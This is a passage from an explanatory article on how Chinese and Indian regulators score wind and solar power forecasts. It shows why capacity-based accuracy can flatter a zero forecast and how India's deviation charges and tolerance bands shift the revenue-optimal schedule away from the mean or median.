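In China, forecast accuracy for wind and solar plants usually means one minus RMSE divided by capacity:

$$\text{capacity-based accuracy} = 1-\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{capacity}} .$$

The two wind power studies described at the start define capacity as the part of the plant that is running, much like India's available capacity. Their formula summarises a whole day or month in one number, whereas the Indian formula produces a separate charge for every 15 minutes.

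The rules behind the charges are largely regional. *内蒙古自治区光伏发电站调度管理办法* (2017), the dispatch rules for solar plants in Inner Mongolia, is based on trial rules for the North China grid and makes plants financially responsible for their results. *新能源场站并网调度协议示范文本* (2021), the national model contract between wind or solar plants and grid companies from 国家能源局 and 国家市场监督管理总局, gives its numbers as reference values that the two sides may adjust.

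Capacity-based accuracy can be high for a useless forecast. Suppose a plant's root mean square output is 27 percent of its capacity. If its operator forecasts zero for every hour, each error equals the output, so RMSE is also 27 percent of capacity. The capacity-based accuracy is then 73 percent, while the norm-based accuracy is zero.

The Korean irradiance data suggest that 27 percent is realistic. Their root mean square is about 300 W/m². For a plant that reaches capacity at 1,000 W/m², a forecast of zero all year would be 70 percent accurate. T-GCN's forecasts for the next 24 hours would be 87 percent accurate and MST-GCN's 90 percent, so a 23 percent reduction in RMSE would raise accuracy by only three points.

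India's charges expose a zero forecast much better. Under the 2026–27 terms, a 100 MW solar plant that schedules nothing and delivers 50 MW would receive the full rate for the first 5 MW, 90 percent of it for the next 5 MW, and nothing for the other 40 MW.

### The best forecast under two prices

A plant that wants to maximise revenue should not necessarily schedule its mean or median output. Let $p$ be the price for scheduled energy, $s$ the price it receives for each unit of surplus and $d$ the price it pays for each unit of shortfall, with $s<p<d$. If it schedules $f$ and delivers $Y$, its revenue is

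$$pf + s\,\max(Y-f,0) - d\,\max(f-Y,0) .$$

Suppose the plant raises its schedule by one small unit. It earns $p$ more. If output turns out to be above $f$, it has one unit less of surplus to sell and loses $s$. If output is below $f$, it has one unit more of shortfall and pays $d$. Let $q$ be the probability that output is below $f$. The gain and the expected cost are equal when $p=(1-q)s+qd$, and so the best schedule is the quantile at level

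$$q=\frac{p-s}{d-s} .$$

The plant's best schedule is the median of its possible output only if a unit of surplus costs as much as a unit of shortfall. If surplus costs more, the plant should schedule above the median, and if shortfall costs more, it should schedule below it.

India prices conventional generators' surpluses and shortfalls differently, and new wind and solar plants will face the same rules. The prices also depend on grid frequency, which falls below 50 hertz when supply is short. Beyond a tolerance of 10 percent of the schedule or 100 MW, whichever is less, surplus earns nothing. A shortfall costs the ordinary price at 50 hertz or above, 150 percent of it between 49.90 and 50 hertz, and 200 percent below 49.90 hertz.

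Ignoring the tolerance, the best quantile to schedule is two thirds when a shortfall costs 150 percent and one half when it costs 200 percent. At 50 hertz or above, a shortfall costs nothing extra, so the plant should schedule the most it could deliver. The plant doesn't know the frequency in advance, so it has to use the expected cost. If it expects a shortfall to cost 100 or 150 percent with equal probability, regardless of its own output, the average is 125 percent and the best quantile $q$ is 0.8. A plant whose output is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 70 MW should then schedule 60 MW, although its mean and median output are both 45 MW.

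This has some logic, since a shortfall at high frequency helps the grid. But it means a persistent bias in a plant's schedules could reflect either a poor forecast or a sensible response to the prices. In the dispute behind Delhi High Court's *Indian Wind Power Association & Ors vs Union Of India* (2026), the Andhra Pradesh dispatch centre accused wind plants of "persistent over-scheduling" under earlier versions of the rules, but the size of the bias alone could not show which explanation is right.

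Rules that charge only for shortfalls instead encourage low forecasts. 陕西省发展和改革委员会's *陕西电力市场合同电量偏差考核实施细则（试行）*, trial rules for contract deviations in Shaanxi province, exempt shortfalls of up to 5 percent of the contracted energy and charge 0.03 yuan per kilowatt-hour beyond that, with no charge for surplus. If surplus energy also earned the full contract price, a generator would do best to commit to so little that it could never fall short.

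### What a tolerance band does

Even when surplus and shortfall lose the same amount, a tolerance band moves the best forecast away from the median. Suppose errors up to $a$ are free and every unit beyond that costs the same in either direction. Raising the schedule slightly increases the charge only when output is more than $a$ below it, and reduces the charge only when output is more than $a$ above it. The best schedule therefore balances the two tails:

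$$P(Y<f-a)=P(Y>f+a) .$$

The way probability is distributed inside the band does not affect the expected charge. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the forecast that minimises the expected charge is still the centre, but the distribution of solar output is rarely symmetric.

The table scales the earlier day-ahead example to a 100 MW plant that reaches capacity at 1,000 W/m². Output will be 76 MW with probability 0.60, 45 MW with probability 0.25 and 15 MW with probability 0.15. The last three columns give the expected loss under India's solar rules, in megawatts valued at the contract rate.

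| Schedule (MW) | RMSE | MAE | Until March 2026 | 2026–27 | From April 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.1, the mean | 22.6 | 20.3 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| 61 | 22.7 | 19.9 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| 66 | 23.7 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| 69.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| 76, the median | 28.3 | 16.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.0 |

The best schedule is 61 MW under the old rules, 66 MW now and 69.1 MW from 2031. Each is the lowest schedule that keeps the most likely output, 76 MW, within the outer limit, where the heavy charge begins. Neither the mean nor the median is the best schedule under any of these rules. The mean loses less than the median under both capacity-based rules but more under the schedule-based one. If two companies had identical information and one scheduled the mean while the other scheduled the median, changing the denominator from capacity to schedule would therefore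 reverse which company lost less.

Under the schedule-based rule, a higher schedule also widens the plant's tolerance band, which is another reason to schedule more than 66 MW.

The Indian Wind Power Association objected that Grid-India's simulation ignored this kind of adaptation. The objection is fair, but adapting may have a modest effect. If the plant in the example kept scheduling 66 MW in 2031, it would lose 12.6 MW, and adapting would reduce that loss by 7 percent.

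### Lower RMSE, higher charges

Under the current rules, the schedules in the table with the lowest RMSE and the lowest MAE both cost more than the 66 MW schedule. A more skilled forecaster can also pay more than a less skilled one. Suppose forecaster A is wrong by 5 MW in each of ten periods at a 100 MW solar plant, while forecaster B is exactly right in nine and wrong by 15 MW in one. B has the lower RMSE (4.7 against 5) and the lower MAE (1.5 against 5). Under the 2026–27 terms, B loses 5.5 MW and A pays nothing, because all of A's errors fall within the free band.

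When errors are mostly larger than the band, the charges behave more like MAE, because each extra megawatt of error beyond the outer limit costs the same. Neither score accounts for prices. Some plants have no fixed tariff and their rate follows the power exchange, so the same error costs more when prices are high. In the 2026 amendment, CERC rejected a daily average price for plants that generate for their owners' use. It kept the price of each 15-minute period because, as Energetica India reports, that better reflects how electricity's value changes over time.

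A plant operator can find out which forecast does best under a particular site's tariff by running each candidate through it on past data. The result applies only to that tariff, and the winning forecast may be poor for other purposes. *新能源功率预测综合评价与预测-决策一体化* (万, 陈 and 鞠, 2026), a review of how to evaluate renewable power forecasts and link them to decisions, lists security analysis, dispatch and stability control as uses for forecasts, alongside trading. A grid operator planning reserves would be misled if it took a schedule of 69.1 MW for the plant's expected output.

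### The case for dividing by capacity

Despite the zero forecast's 73 percent, a capacity-based figure has advantages for a regulator. It is defined whenever the plant has equipment able to run, even at zero output, where MAPE is undefined. A schedule-based figure is undefined when the schedule is zero and erratic when it is small, as for solar plants at dawn and dusk. The power committee for India's southern region raised this problem and suggested keeping $X$ at 5 permanently. If a 100 MW plant schedules 1 MW and delivers 2, its deviation is 100 percent with an $X$ of 0 and 17 percent with an $X$ of 5. CERC chose 0 but told the national dispatch centre to devise a procedure for very small schedules after March 2031.

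Capacity is also easy to audit, because an inspector can count the working inverters. The plant can't widen its tolerance by declaring a higher schedule. Dividing errors by capacity gives each megawatt of error at a given plant the same weight at noon or at dusk, which matches the burden on the grid.

The 73 percent is a problem mainly when readers take it for a measure of skill. When used to set charges, the percentage only determines which price applies to each megawatt of error, and a regulator who finds the charges too lenient can narrow the bands.
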